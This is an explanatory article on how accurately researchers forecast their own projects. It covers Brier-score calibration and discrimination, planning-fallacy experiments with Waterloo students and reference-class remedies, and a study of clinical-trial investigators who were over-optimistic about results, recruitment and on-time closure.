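# How well researchers forecast the success of their own projects

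## What calibration means when researchers forecast their own projects

Researchers leading clinical trials gave their own trials, on average, a 72% chance of closing on time, and 13% of the trials did. Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022) collected these forecasts within about six months of each trial's registration and reported the results in *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*.

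Researchers regularly forecast the success of their own projects, though they seldom write down a number. A grant application implies that the work will probably succeed, and a project plan with an end date implies that the team will probably meet it. Funders, employers and patients act on these implied claims, so their accuracy matters. The tools for checking it come largely from meteorology, where forecasters have compared their probabilities with the weather for more than half a century.

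### Which event, and whose forecast

A research project can succeed in one respect and fail in another. It may get a positive result, meaning that the treatment or hypothesis turns out as hoped. The team may recruit as many participants as it planned, or finish by the date it gave. A journal may accept the paper, or a funder the proposal. The finding may also replicate, meaning that someone tests the same claim with new data and gets the same answer. These outcomes have different causes. Reviewers decide on acceptance, for example, while a positive result depends on whether the hypothesis is true and whether the study is large enough to show it. A researcher might therefore forecast one outcome well and another badly, which a single "chance of success" would hide.

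Even a forecast of a single event needs a rule, fixed in advance, for what counts as success. Benjamin and colleagues counted recruitment as successful only if a trial reached 100% of its registered target, and closure as timely only if it happened by the date first registered. A trial that enrolled 99 of 100 planned patients therefore failed, as did one that closed a week late. Some of the gap between 72% and 13% may exist because investigators read "on time" as "more or less on time", which is easier to achieve.

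Replication is the hardest outcome to define. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, repeated studies from 164 papers and judged the results by thirteen published criteria. The share of papers that replicated ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%, depending on the criterion. Under the strictest, a paper replicated if the original effect fell within the range of values compatible with the new data. Under the most lenient, it replicated if the effect in the combined old and new data differed from zero, which favours success because the original positive result is counted again. The usual test, a statistically significant result in the same direction, gave 49.3%. A forecaster who gave every paper a 50% chance of replicating would look well calibrated by the usual test, far too optimistic by the strictest and too pessimistic by the most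 lenient.

Statisticians have not settled which criterion for replication success is best. In *Evaluation of replication success*, van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026) examined seven methods under conditions like those of the same project and concluded that one original study and one replication often provide too little information for a firm conclusion. A forecast of replication can therefore score worse because the recorded outcome is wrong.

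It also matters who makes the forecast. A self-forecast comes from an insider, someone who is proposing or carrying out the project. An outsider forecast comes from someone with no part in it, such as a reviewer, a funder's staff member, or a trader in a prediction market, where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens and the price serves as a probability. The insider knows the equipment, the team and the pilot data, and has a stake in the answer. Much of the best-known work on how well scientists predict research concerns outsiders, so it cannot be used to measure how well researchers forecast their own projects. Insiders may not always be more optimistic than outsiders. Benjamin and colleagues cite an earlier study of neurologists in which co-investigators on a trial were no more optimistic about the treatment than independent experts.

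### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) defines calibration as a match between stated probabilities and how often events happened. Among all past forecasts of about 80%, the event should have happened about 80% of the time. A researcher is overconfident if only half of their "80%" projects succeed, and underconfident if four in five of their "50%" projects do. One failed project at 80% doesn't show that a researcher is miscalibrated, since a calibrated forecaster expects one such failure in five.

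A forecaster can be calibrated across a set of projects without distinguishing strong projects from weak ones, by giving every project the base rate (the share of comparable projects that succeeded). Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to projects that succeed than to projects that fail, whatever the overall level of the forecasts. A common measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1.

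A base rate depends on which projects are counted. Benjamin and colleagues took their base rate for timely closure from 7,327 similar trials in the same registry. Of these, 27% had closed on time, about twice the share among the trials in their survey. The larger set included only trials with a recorded completion date, so it left out any that were overdue and still running.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, combines calibration and discrimination in one number. It is the average of (x − y)² over all the forecasts, where x is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the project succeeds and 0.49 if it fails, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

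Squaring the gap has a useful consequence. Suppose a project's true chance is p and the researcher states x. The expected score is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on what the researcher states, and the term before it is smallest when x equals p. Someone who cares only about the score therefore does best by stating exactly what they believe. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

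The average score also splits into parts. Group the projects by the probability their researchers stated and find the success rate in each group. Then

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + outcome uncertainty.

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the success rate of its group. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's success rate and the overall success rate, so it grows as the forecasts sort projects into groups with more widely different success rates. It measures the same ability as the AUC on a different scale. Outcome uncertainty is r(1 − r), where r is the overall success rate. It is largest when successes and failures are equally common, and no forecaster can change it, so raw Brier scores from different sets of projects are not comparable. A score of 0.20 is respectable when half the projects succeed, since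 always forecasting the base rate would score 0.25, but poor when 13% succeed, since the base rate would then score about 0.11.

### A worked example

Suppose researchers give each of 100 projects a 70% chance of success, and 25 succeed. The squared error is 0.09 for each success and 0.49 for each failure, an average of 0.39. Forecasting 50% for every project would have averaged 0.25, and forecasting the base rate of 25% would have averaged 0.1875.

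Suppose another group of researchers, with the same number of projects and successes, says 90% for half of its projects and 50% for the other half. Of the 50 projects at 90%, 20 succeed (40%). Of the 50 at 50%, 5 succeed (10%). The score is 0.37, hardly better than saying 70% for everything and far worse than saying the base rate for everything. But these researchers can tell to some extent which projects are more likely to succeed. Replacing each "90%" with 40% and each "50%" with 10% lowers the score to 0.165, which beats the base rate.

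| Forecasts for the 100 projects | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Outcome uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% for all | 0.2025 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.39 |
| 50% for all | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| 25% for all (the base rate) | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 90% for half, 50% for half | 0.205 | 0.0225 | 0.1875 | 0.37 |
| The same, corrected to 40% and 10% | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.1875 | 0.165 |

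So badly inflated forecasts can still be informative. The researchers who said 90% and 50% overestimated success by 50 and 40 points, yet their AUC is 0.70. If a funder backed only their "90%" projects, 40% would succeed, against 25% of projects drawn at random. For the researchers who said 70% every time, recalibration (adjusting stated probabilities by a rule learned from how earlier ones turned out) can bring the forecasts down to 25%, but it cannot separate projects that were given the same number.

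The Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy that applies behavioural research to policy, argues in a 2025 report that calibration should come first in everyday judgement, because almost anyone can learn it while great forecasting is beyond most people. For someone choosing between proposals, discrimination matters more, because they can correct for a known inflation in the forecasts but can't recover information the forecasts lack. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, shows how misleading calibration error can be on its own, using image classifiers, programs that assign pictures to categories. On one set of images, a recalibration method cut a standard classifier's measured miscalibration to about a seventh of its former value. But it also reduced discrimination so much that the Brier score more than doubled and the share of misclassified pictures rose from about 5% to 11%.

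The correction in the worked example also looks better than it would in practice, because it is fitted to the outcomes of the same projects it is scored on. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026), a machine-learning paper that splits Brier scores in the same way, warns that a correction fitted to a finite set of outcomes can look too good on that set. A fair test would fit the correction to earlier projects and score it on later ones.

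### Why one researcher's calibration is hard to measure

Calibration is easy to check with 100 projects, but hardly any researcher has that many. Suppose someone has finished 20 projects, gave each the same probability of success, and saw about half succeed. The standard error of a success rate r over n projects, the typical size of its chance error, is √(r(1 − r)/n), which here is about 11 percentage points. A researcher whose true success rate is 50% could easily see anywhere from 6 to 14 successes in 20, or 30% to 70%. If the person in this example had forecast 70% each time, their record would not clearly show whether they were overconfident or unlucky. Halving the standard error would take 80 projects. Twenty projects are enough to detect a gap as large as the one between 72% and 13%, but not moderate overconfidence.

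Real forecasts also vary from project to project, which leaves fewer projects at each stated probability. If 20 projects are spread evenly over four levels of stated probability, each level has five, and the standard error of its success rate is up to 22 percentage points. Merging neighbouring levels reduces this error, but the result then depends on where the analyst draws the boundaries. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted 86 rain forecasts for Niamey, in Niger, and the apparent calibration changed drastically between nine, ten and eleven equal bins. They propose letting an algorithm choose the bins, on the assumption that the true success rate never falls as the stated probability rises. This removes the analyst's discretion but adds no data. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) notes that distortions from binning matter less in larger datasets,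 so they remain a concern with 20 projects.

Even 20 projects is a lot for one researcher. Borah, Dhal Samanta and colleagues (2024), in *In India, most principal investigators have run very few trials*, counted 3,916 principal investigators in the Indian trial registry. About three quarters had run a single trial of the types studied, and 14 had run 20 or more. All but one of those 14 worked for drug companies or for firms that run trials under contract. Fordyce, Roe and colleagues (2019), in *Trends in clinical trial investigator workforce and turnover*, found that 49.6% of the 172,453 investigators in a US Food and Drug Administration database had filed for only one drug trial between 1999 and 2015. Sponsors did not have to submit the form behind that database, so it misses some trials, and both counts leave out the investigators' other research. But an investigator with one recorded trial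 would need 19 uncounted projects to reach 20.

Researchers may also wait years to learn whether their forecasts were right. The Behavioural Insights Team describes nine physicians who were right only about 20% of the time when they felt 80% sure that a patient had pneumonia. When American weather forecasters gave an 80% chance of rain, it rained about 80% of the time. The team attributes the difference to feedback, since the forecasters made thousands of predictions and often learned the result within hours. Benjamin and colleagues collected 740 responses about trials registered from 2013 to 2017, and by June 2019 they could establish the main result of 104 trials. They suspect that the trials that had reported by then were not typical of the rest.

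When a funder turns down a proposal and nobody else pays for it, the applicant's forecast of, say, an 80% chance of success can't be checked against an outcome. The record then covers only funded projects, and the applicant's success rate on those may be higher or lower than it would have been on everything they proposed.

For these reasons, most studies pool forecasts from many researchers who each contribute one or two, so the scores describe a community. Benjamin and colleagues say this about their own study, in which each investigator forecast one trial. Pooled scores can make individuals look better or worse calibrated than they are. Suppose everyone in a field forecasts a 70% chance of success, but half the researchers succeed 90% of the time and the other half 50%. The field succeeds 70% of the time and looks perfectly calibrated, even though none of its researchers are.

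## How long projects take: experiments on the planning fallacy

In the best-known research on self-forecasts, psychologists ask people when they will finish a task and then record when they do. The idea comes from Kahneman and Tversky's *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report for the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency that they published in 1979. They remarked that scientists and writers are notorious for underestimating how long a project will take, even after missing many earlier schedules. They used the term "planning fallacy" for expecting one's own task to go to plan while knowing that similar tasks usually ran late. They gave no figures for scientists, and the one study of completion times they cited was about engineers estimating how long power station repairs would take.

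### The curriculum project and the two views

Kahneman had seen the fallacy in a team he assembled in Israel to write a high-school textbook on judgement and decision making, which he describes in *Beware the 'inside view'*. After about a year of weekly meetings, he asked each member to write down privately how long the group would need to finish a draft. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the group's curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox recalled that about 40% of them had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years, and he rated Kahneman's team slightly below average.

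The group carried on anyway and finished the book eight years later, but nobody ever used it. An earlier account by Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, reproduced in the LessWrong post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, dates the meeting to 1976 and adds that forecasting was the field of those present and that none of them disputed the relevance of Fox's figures.

Fox's written estimate had been about two years, like everyone else's. He knew how other teams had done but had not connected that with his own team. His first forecast took what Kahneman and Tversky later called the inside view, which starts from the plan for the project itself. His answer about the other teams took the outside view, which starts from how similar projects turned out. Team members can take the outside view themselves. Fox was on the team throughout, so both of his estimates were self-forecasts.

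Forecasts made from the inside view tend to be too early because a plan leaves out most of what could go wrong. Kahneman lists divorces, illnesses and trouble with officials among the things that delayed his team. Each such event is too unlikely to plan for, but a long project is exposed to many of them. If a project faces ten independent hazards, each with a 10% chance of delaying it, the chance of at least one delay is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Kahneman and Tversky add that padding the schedule rarely helps enough, because the new estimate stays too close to the original.

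The story illustrates the planning fallacy well but is weak evidence for it, because Kahneman calls the accuracy of the seven-to-ten-year forecast a fluke and Fox's figures came from memory. Testing the idea required many people and recorded dates.

### Five studies of students

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, began with 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in Canada who were close to finishing an honours thesis. Each student gave three predictions by telephone of when they would submit it: a best estimate, a date if everything went as well as possible, and a date if everything went as badly as possible. The course coordinator then recorded when each student submitted their thesis.

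The students' best guesses of how long their theses would take averaged 33.9 days, but the theses took an average of 55.5. About 30% of the students finished within their best guess, and only 49% finished within their worst-case estimate, which averaged 48.6 days. The averages leave out four students who had still not finished two semesters later, so the average delay for the whole group was longer.

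Predicted and actual times nonetheless had a correlation of 0.77, so students who expected to take longer generally did. As in the worked example of inflated probabilities, the forecasts ranked the cases fairly well even though their level was wrong.

The next three studies used shorter tasks. In the second, 104 students each named an academic task and another task, such as cleaning a flat or fixing a bicycle, that they intended to finish within a week. In the third, 78 students thought aloud into a tape recorder while forecasting when they would finish a school project. In the fourth, 123 students forecast when they would finish a computer tutorial that took about an hour, and the computer logged the time without their knowing.

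| Task | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by predicted date | Average stated confidence | Correlation of predicted and actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 29.7% | not asked | 0.77 |
| Academic work planned for the week | 5.8 | 10.7 | 37.1% | 74.1% | 0.36 |
| Other tasks planned for the week | 5.0 | 9.2 | 42.5% | 69.9% | 0.48 |
| School project, thinking aloud | 6.0 | 7.1 | 43.6% | 83.5% | 0.81 |
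| Computer tutorial, ordinary forecast | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29.3% | not asked | 0.60 |

The confidence column makes it possible to check the students' calibration. Students who were on average 74% sure of a date met it 37% of the time, and those who were 84% sure met it 44% of the time. Their confidence was also a poor guide to which tasks would be on time. In the second study, surer students were slightly more likely to meet their dates, with a correlation of 0.29 for academic work, and in the third there was no reliable relation. In 1995 the same three psychologists reported a more direct test, in which students gave the dates by which they were 50%, 75% and 99% sure of finishing a project. The shares who finished by those dates were 13%, 19% and 45%, respectively.

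No single correction would fit all the tasks. The theses took about 1.6 times as long as predicted, the week's academic work about 1.8 times and the school projects about 1.2 times. Multiplying the school-project forecasts by 1.6, the ratio for the theses, would have made them far too late.

The fifth study compared self-forecasts with outsider forecasts. Another 123 students each read about one of the 41 people who had made an ordinary forecast for the computer tutorial. They saw that person's deadline and predicted date, and either the person's written thoughts, their report of when they usually finished such work, or both. The work took 6.8 days on average. The people doing it had predicted 5.5 days and the outsiders predicted 8.5, so the outsiders overestimated by slightly more than the others underestimated. The outsiders' forecasts correlated with the actual times about as well as the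 self-forecasts did, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.64.

### How the plan crowds out the record

Buehler and colleagues attribute the bias to the way people predict a finishing date, which is by imagining themselves doing the task, step by step, until it is done. The tape recordings from the third study fit this explanation. About 71% of the students' thoughts were plans for the project and 3% were about possible problems. Another 7% concerned their own past projects, nearly all of them successes. In the fifth study, 48% of the outsiders mentioned the other person's past record, while only 2.4% of the people doing the work mentioned their own.

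Remembering past projects is not enough, because the forecaster must also decide which of them are comparable. Every essay or experiment differs somewhat from the last, so it is easy to conclude that no earlier one applies. The fourth study tested this by asking one group of students, before they forecast, how close to their deadlines they usually finished. They said about a day, and were then told to keep this experience in mind. They predicted 5.3 days, almost the same as the 5.5 days predicted by students who were not asked about their past deadlines.

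Finally, people explain away earlier delays. A student who blames a broken printer for last term's late essay has no reason to expect this term's to be late. In the third study, each student described one time they had finished late and one time a friend had, and judges rated the reasons on seven-point scales. The students gave more temporary causes for their own lateness than for the friend's (4.7 against 3.8) and causes more specific to that one project (4.2 against 3.6).

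The claim that people blame past delays on outside circumstances is the weakest part of this account. The judges rated the students' own excuses only slightly more external than their friends' (3.4 against 2.9), a difference that fell short of the usual threshold for significance. In the fourth study, students who finished late did not rate their reasons as significantly more external than students who finished on time. There is better evidence that people regard past delays as one-offs, though Buehler and colleagues acknowledge that the students chose which episode to describe and may have picked one that really was unusual.

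In the third study, students who met their predicted date were no more likely to have mentioned their past than students who missed it. Hardly anyone mentioned the past, so the study could not properly test for a link between mentioning it and forecasting accurately. The thinking-aloud data show what people attend to when they forecast, but not that attending to something else would have improved any particular forecast.

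### Memory, audiences and deadlines

Michael Roy and colleagues argued in 2005 that people do use past experience to forecast, but misremember how long earlier tasks took and carry the error into the next forecast. Friesdorf suggests in a 2020 doctoral dissertation in psychology, *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future*, that this may apply mainly to tasks of a few minutes done in one sitting, such as those Roy tested. Most tasks in the planning-fallacy studies were spread over days.

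The fourth Waterloo study is also evidence against faulty memory as the main cause of the planning fallacy. Students recalled usually finishing about a day before their deadlines, but they finished the tutorial about three to five days before its deadline. If they had based their forecasts on those memories, they would have predicted finishing later than they did, but they predicted finishing earlier. Buehler, Griffin and MacDonald reported in 1997 that Canadian taxpayers posted their tax forms about a week later than they predicted, although they remembered their past record correctly.

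Memory may still play some part. In one of Friesdorf's experiments, students who recalled past projects after making a forecast remembered finishing them about a day earlier than they had expected to at the time. Students who recalled the projects before forecasting remembered finishing within half a day of when they had expected to. Making an optimistic forecast may lead people to remember finishing past projects earlier, though Friesdorf notes that the instructions may also have prompted the second group to report later dates.

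A forecaster might also name an early date to impress whoever is asking. In the second study, Buehler and colleagues told half of the students that its purpose was to check the accuracy of their predictions. If the students had been showing off, this warning should have made them more careful, but both halves were equally optimistic. In 2006, however, Pezzo, Pezzo and Stone found that people who predicted anonymously showed no optimistic bias. The two results are compatible, because the warned students still gave their predictions to a researcher. Grant applicants have a much stronger reason to impress than students filling in a questionnaire, so the result from Buehler and colleagues cannot rule out this motive in grant proposals.

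Another possible explanation is that people make reasonable forecasts but then let the work drift toward the deadline. In *The Planning Fallacy*, a set of lecture slides on an economic model, Brunnermeier (2008) describes the fallacy as both underestimating how long a task will take and leaving most of the effort to the end. In the Waterloo data, students given one week to do a one-hour computer tutorial finished it after 4.3 days on average, and students given two weeks finished it after 9.1 days.

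In the second study, 62 students had an outside deadline for their academic work, 12.9 days away on average. They predicted they would finish in 5.9 days but took 11.0. About 81% met the deadline, while 39% finished by the time they had predicted. Their finishing times correlated strongly with the deadlines (0.82), but their predictions correlated only weakly with them (0.23). In the third study, students wrote down the deadline before they made their forecasts. Their predictions then followed it closely, and the average error was only about a day.

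Much of the lateness in these studies was measured against private targets that the students could miss without consequence. The forecasts were still inaccurate, since the students had said they were confident of the dates, but it also means that the deadline for a piece of work may be a better guide to when it will arrive than its author's estimate.

### Remedies

Kahneman and Tversky proposed a correction in five steps. The forecaster chooses a reference class, meaning a set of comparable past projects, and finds how long they took. The forecaster then makes an intuitive estimate for the project in hand, judges how well such estimates predict outcomes, and moves the estimate towards the class average accordingly:

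corrected estimate = class average + r × (own estimate − class average),

where r is the correlation one would expect between estimates and outcomes. If comparable doctorates took 60 months on average, a student expects to need 40, and r is 0.5, the corrected estimate is 50 months. If r is zero the estimate is worthless and the answer is 60.

The formula corrects estimates that are too extreme for the evidence behind them. It only partly corrects a general tendency to guess low. If every student guesses 20 months short, the corrected estimates are still 10 months short on average. Kahneman and Tversky said in 1977 that nobody had evaluated their procedures systematically.

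Buehler and colleagues tested a simpler version in their fourth study. One group of students reported how close to the deadline they usually finished, worked out the date they would finish the tutorial if they followed that habit, and wrote a plausible story of how it might happen. Their predicted and actual finishing times both averaged 7.0 days, and 60% of them finished by their predicted date, compared with 29% of students who forecast in the ordinary way.

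But their individual forecasts were no closer to the truth. The typical miss was 1.9 days, compared with 1.8 in the ordinary group, because some students had become too pessimistic while others remained too optimistic. Like the worst-case dates in the thesis study, this method removed the average bias but did not show which projects would run late. An unbiased average is useful to a funder scheduling a large portfolio, but much less useful to a supervisor waiting for one thesis.

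Friesdorf tested whether a fuller form of reference class forecasting works for personal projects. In four experiments with 1,425 people, participants listed similar past projects and how early or late they had finished each one, then forecast a current project with that record in view. Three of the four experiments gave some evidence of less optimistic predictions. In the last experiment, 484 American adults recruited online forecast work, personal or academic projects. Those who had reviewed their past projects expected to finish an average of 0.6 days before their deadline, compared with 1.8 days for those who simply made a forecast. One of the student experiments found little benefit, but a software error had lost the predictions from two of its six groups, including the one that received the full procedure. Friesdorf suspects that people using the method shift their dates by a crude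 amount rather than one suited to their own record.

Of the 240 people in that student experiment who said whether they had already heard of the planning fallacy, 109 had, and their forecasts were no less biased than the others'. In Friesdorf's first two experiments, acknowledging that they usually finished later than expected did not lead people to predict later dates for their next project.

Other remedies change how people plan. Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016), in *Backward planning*, asked participants to plan from the finished task back to the present. In the first of their four experiments, 232 students planned the preparations for an imaginary dinner date. In all four, people who planned backwards predicted later finishing times than people who planned forwards or in any order they liked. Only the fourth experiment recorded when people actually finished, so it is the only one that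 could show whether the method improves forecasts. In that experiment, the backward planners' predictions were less biased.

Wiese and colleagues also reviewed the evidence on whether listing a task's steps reduces the bias. Justin Kruger and Matt Evans found that it did, but two other sets of experiments found no reduction. Listing steps seems to help less when the steps are few or easy, or when the task lies far in the future, and drawing up a detailed plan sometimes makes people more optimistic. Prompting people to think about obstacles has reduced the bias in some studies but not in others. These findings are discouraging for grant applicants, who typically have to submit a detailed plan for work that may begin a year later.

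### From student tasks to research projects

Student tasks are a reasonable model of one way researchers' projects run late. Wiese and colleagues distinguish the time spent working on a task from the date it is finished, and people predict the working time better. The date slips because of interruptions, competing duties and procrastination, and a scientist with teaching, committees and other papers has many of these. The bias also appears in taxpayers, so it is not limited to students.

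The Waterloo tasks still differ greatly from a multi-year project. The honours thesis comes closest, since it was long, new to the student and had no firm external deadline, and its delay in days was by far the largest. But the students made their forecasts about a month before they expected to finish, when most of the uncertainty should have been resolved. Grant applicants forecast three or five years ahead, often before hiring anyone, which could make their errors much larger. On the other hand, large projects have budgets, milestones and staff who monitor the schedule, all of which the students lacked.

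Not all records of organised projects show the bias. *Planning for the planning fallacy*, an article published by the Project Management Institute, examined two sets of project records and found little or no planning fallacy in cost or duration in the second. The small delays in that set were about the same size for large and small projects. The article concludes that cognitive bias cannot be the only cause of overruns. An organisation that keeps records of its past projects can use the outside view routinely. Wiese and colleagues report that reference class forecasting has reduced time and cost overruns in large construction projects, where planners can look up how earlier projects went, but that forecasters can seldom identify comparable projects so easily. This would be especially hard for a laboratory trying something new.

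None of these experiments followed working academics. Buehler and colleagues mention professors who carry home a full briefcase every Friday and never get past the first job or two, but only as a familiar anecdote. The investigators who overestimated their trials' chances of closing on time are better evidence about professional researchers, though a trial can close late because patients do not enrol, a delay that students writing essays don't face.

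Participants in the experiments also predicted only when they would finish a task, on the assumption that they would finish it. That assumption is fair for an essay, but it was less fair for the honours theses, since four of the 37 were still missing after two semesters. It would have been badly wrong for Fox's curriculum teams. Kahneman recalls that until Fox spoke, his own group had never considered that it might fail.

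## Principal investigators forecasting their own clinical trials

Clinical trials are useful for testing how well researchers forecast their own projects, because investigators publish their plans before they know the results. On ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry run by the US government, they state how many patients they aim to enrol and when they expect to finish collecting data on the main outcome. Benjamin and colleagues used these records to score forecasts by principal investigators, the researchers in charge of the trials. The team knew of only two earlier studies that had directly tested trial investigators' judgements, and neither had focused on principal investigators.

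### A survey of 4,443 investigators

From September 2013 to April 2017, the team searched the registry every month for new trials that had not yet begun recruiting. They kept trials that planned to enrol at least 20 patients and had a site or sponsor in a country with strong trial oversight, but left out those that aimed only to show that a treatment was not much worse than an existing one. They then emailed 4,443 principal investigators about one trial each. The survey took at most five minutes and was unpaid, and 740 investigators (16.7%) answered.

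Each investigator gave the probability that the trial would find a statistically significant benefit on its primary outcome (the main measure it was designed to test), that it would reach its enrolment target, and that it would close by the date first registered. The team later used publications, press releases and the registry to find out what had happened, and emailed investigators when they couldn't find the answer there. They stopped in June 2019, when they had primary outcomes for 100 trials, and four late replies brought the total to 104. By then 281 trials had closed or been abandoned, and the planned closing dates of 536 had passed.

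| | Positive primary outcome | Full recruitment | Closing on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials scored | 104 | 281 | 536 |
| Mean forecast | 59.6% | 78.8% | 72.2% |
| How often it happened | 43.3% | 42.7% | 13.4% |
| Share of forecasts at 90% or more | 22.1% | 56.2% | 33.6% |
| Investigators' Brier score | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Base rate from other trials | 48.3% | 54.0% | 27.3% |
| Brier score from always forecasting that base rate | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
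| AUC (95% interval) | 0.76 (0.65–0.85) | 0.64 (0.57–0.70) | 0.55 (0.47–0.62) |

Investigators were too optimistic about positive results, recruitment and timing. Their forecasts of positive results scored no better than saying 50% every time, and their forecasts of recruitment and timing scored much worse than that.

Of the 104 investigators, 23 forecast a 90% or higher chance of a positive result, which is hard to justify from the design of a trial alone. Investigators usually choose a sample size that gives 80% or 90% power, meaning an 80% or 90% chance of a significant result if the treatment works as well as they assume. Benjamin and colleagues point out that someone running a realistic trial with 80% power should therefore rarely forecast more than 80%. The sensible forecast is usually far lower, because the treatment may not work. If half of all treatments work as well as assumed and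 the rest do nothing, the chance of a significant benefit is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.025, or about 41%, close to the 43% that occurred.

Sixteen of the 281 investigators gave their trial a 10% chance or less of enrolling its full target. Investigators who were this pessimistic about recruitment or timing made more accurate forecasts than those who gave moderate answers. Benjamin and colleagues question whether anyone should start a trial they expect to fall short.

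### Ranking results but not dates

Investigators' forecasts distinguished trials with positive results from the others fairly well (AUC 0.76). Of the 61 trials given more than a 50% chance of a positive result, 56% had one, compared with about 26% of the other 43, a rate calculated from the published counts. Forecasts of closing on time were almost uninformative, as 14% of the trials given more than a 50% chance did so, compared with about 11% of the rest. For recruitment, the rates were 48% and about 15%, although only 46 trials were in the less confident group.

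The components of the Brier score show the same pattern. The paper puts miscalibration at 0.064 for positive results, 0.150 for recruitment and 0.406 for timing. Subtracting the Brier score from the sum of miscalibration and outcome uncertainty gives a discrimination term of about 0.06 for positive results, 0.015 for recruitment and almost nothing for timing. Perfectly correcting the miscalibration would therefore lower the score for positive results from 0.25 to about 0.19, which is better than the 0.25 from always forecasting the average. The same correction would lower the score for timing from 0.52 to about 0.11, but always forecasting 13% would do almost as well. These gains are upper limits because they assume a correction fitted to the same trials.

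Benjamin and colleagues did not test why investigators could rank their trials by the chance of a positive result but not by the chance of closing on time. One likely reason is that investigators choose their own closing dates. Someone who expects slow recruitment can register a later date and still feel 80% sure of meeting it, so the date already reflects what they know about the trial's speed and the probability adds little. They cannot adjust the test of a positive result this way, because the usual significance threshold is the same for every trial.

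When an investigator registers a trial, earlier studies have often given some idea of whether the treatment works. But delays come mostly from things that have yet to happen, such as a hospital taking months to approve the study or fewer eligible patients turning up than expected. Planners who work from the inside view tend to leave such events out, whichever trial they are planning.

Investigators' forecasts of a positive result varied more than their recruitment forecasts. About 15% of investigators gave a positive result a 10% chance or less, and 22% gave it 90% or more. More than half of the recruitment forecasts were 90% or higher, and trials with nearly the same forecast are hard to rank.

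The study collected no outsider forecasts of the same trials, so it cannot show whether investigators drew on private knowledge or only on information visible in the registry. The 104 trials included early and late phases, drugs, devices and behavioural treatments, and any informed reader could guess that some kinds succeed more often than others.

### Testing the limits of the survey

Five out of six investigators did not answer, and those who did may have been unusually confident. In a random sample, 100 non-respondents had publication records similar to the respondents', and their trials resembled most of the respondents' trials. But nobody knows what the non-respondents would have forecast.

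The response rate leaves real doubt about whether investigators in general are too optimistic about their results, but hardly any doubt that they are too optimistic about closing on time. This conclusion rests on a rough calculation, which assumes that the non-respondents' trials fared as well as the others. For the whole group of 4,443 to have been right on average about closing on time, the non-respondents would have needed an average forecast of about 2%, or about 18% if the true rate of closing on time was 27.3%. It is hard to believe that researchers registered dates they thought they would almost certainly miss. For positive results, the non-respondents would have needed an average forecast of only 40%, which is entirely plausible.

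The survey also collected only one forecast from each investigator, so it cannot show whether a few people were very optimistic or most were moderately so. An AUC across 104 people also mixes differences between trials with differences in how optimistic the investigators are. If some investigators habitually say 90% and others 60%, the AUC falls even if each person could rank their own trials well.

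The trials with known results were not typical either. Of the 104, 38.5% were phase 3 trials, the large late-stage trials that usually precede drug approval, compared with 20% of the non-respondents' trials. About 12% concerned cancer, compared with 43%. Researchers also tend to report positive results sooner, so the eventual success rate may be lower than the 43.3% seen so far, which would make the investigators even more over-optimistic than they appear. When Benjamin and colleagues reanalysed only the 104 trials for which they knew all three outcomes, the forecasts of recruitment and timing were somewhat more accurate, which suggests that trials that report early also run more smoothly.

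The sample for closing dates is much less selective, because a trial counted as late once its planned closing date passed and it was still open. It mainly omits trials due to close after June 2019. But its success rate was 13.4%, much lower than the base rate of 27.3%.

Most of that gap exists because the base rate leaves out overdue trials that were still running, while the survey sample counts them as failures. Of the surveyed trials, 281 had closed or been abandoned. If these included all 72 trials that ended on time, as one would expect, about 26% of the trials that had ended did so on time, nearly the same as the base rate.

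The mean forecast of 72.2% is far too high, exceeding the sample's success rate by 59 percentage points and the base rate by 45. Even if 27.3% of the surveyed trials had closed on time, the 45-point gap would have added about 0.20 to the Brier score, on top of about 0.20 from outcome uncertainty. The total of about 0.40, minus a little for discrimination, would still be much worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time. The sample's success rate is a better guide than the base rate to whether a new trial will meet its date, because it includes trials that never reached a recorded end.

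Investigators may also have given forecasts they did not believe. Some may have wanted to project confidence. Others may have answered 50%, the most common forecast for a trial's result, because researchers are supposed to be in equipoise (genuine uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better) before they randomly assign patients to treatments. Well over 90% of forecasts were multiples of five or simple fractions, which may mean that investigators gave them little thought. Careless forecasts would explain a poor ranking of trials, but they would not by themselves raise the average forecast.

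### Oncologists forecasting other people's trials

Outsiders' forecasts of trial results are much less optimistic. In *Can Oncologists Predict the Efficacy of Treatments in Randomized Trials?* (2021), Benjamin, Mandel and colleagues asked 137 cancer specialists about ongoing trials testing treatments in their own specialty. On average, the oncologists gave the trials a 34% chance of a positive primary outcome, and 40% of the trials were positive.

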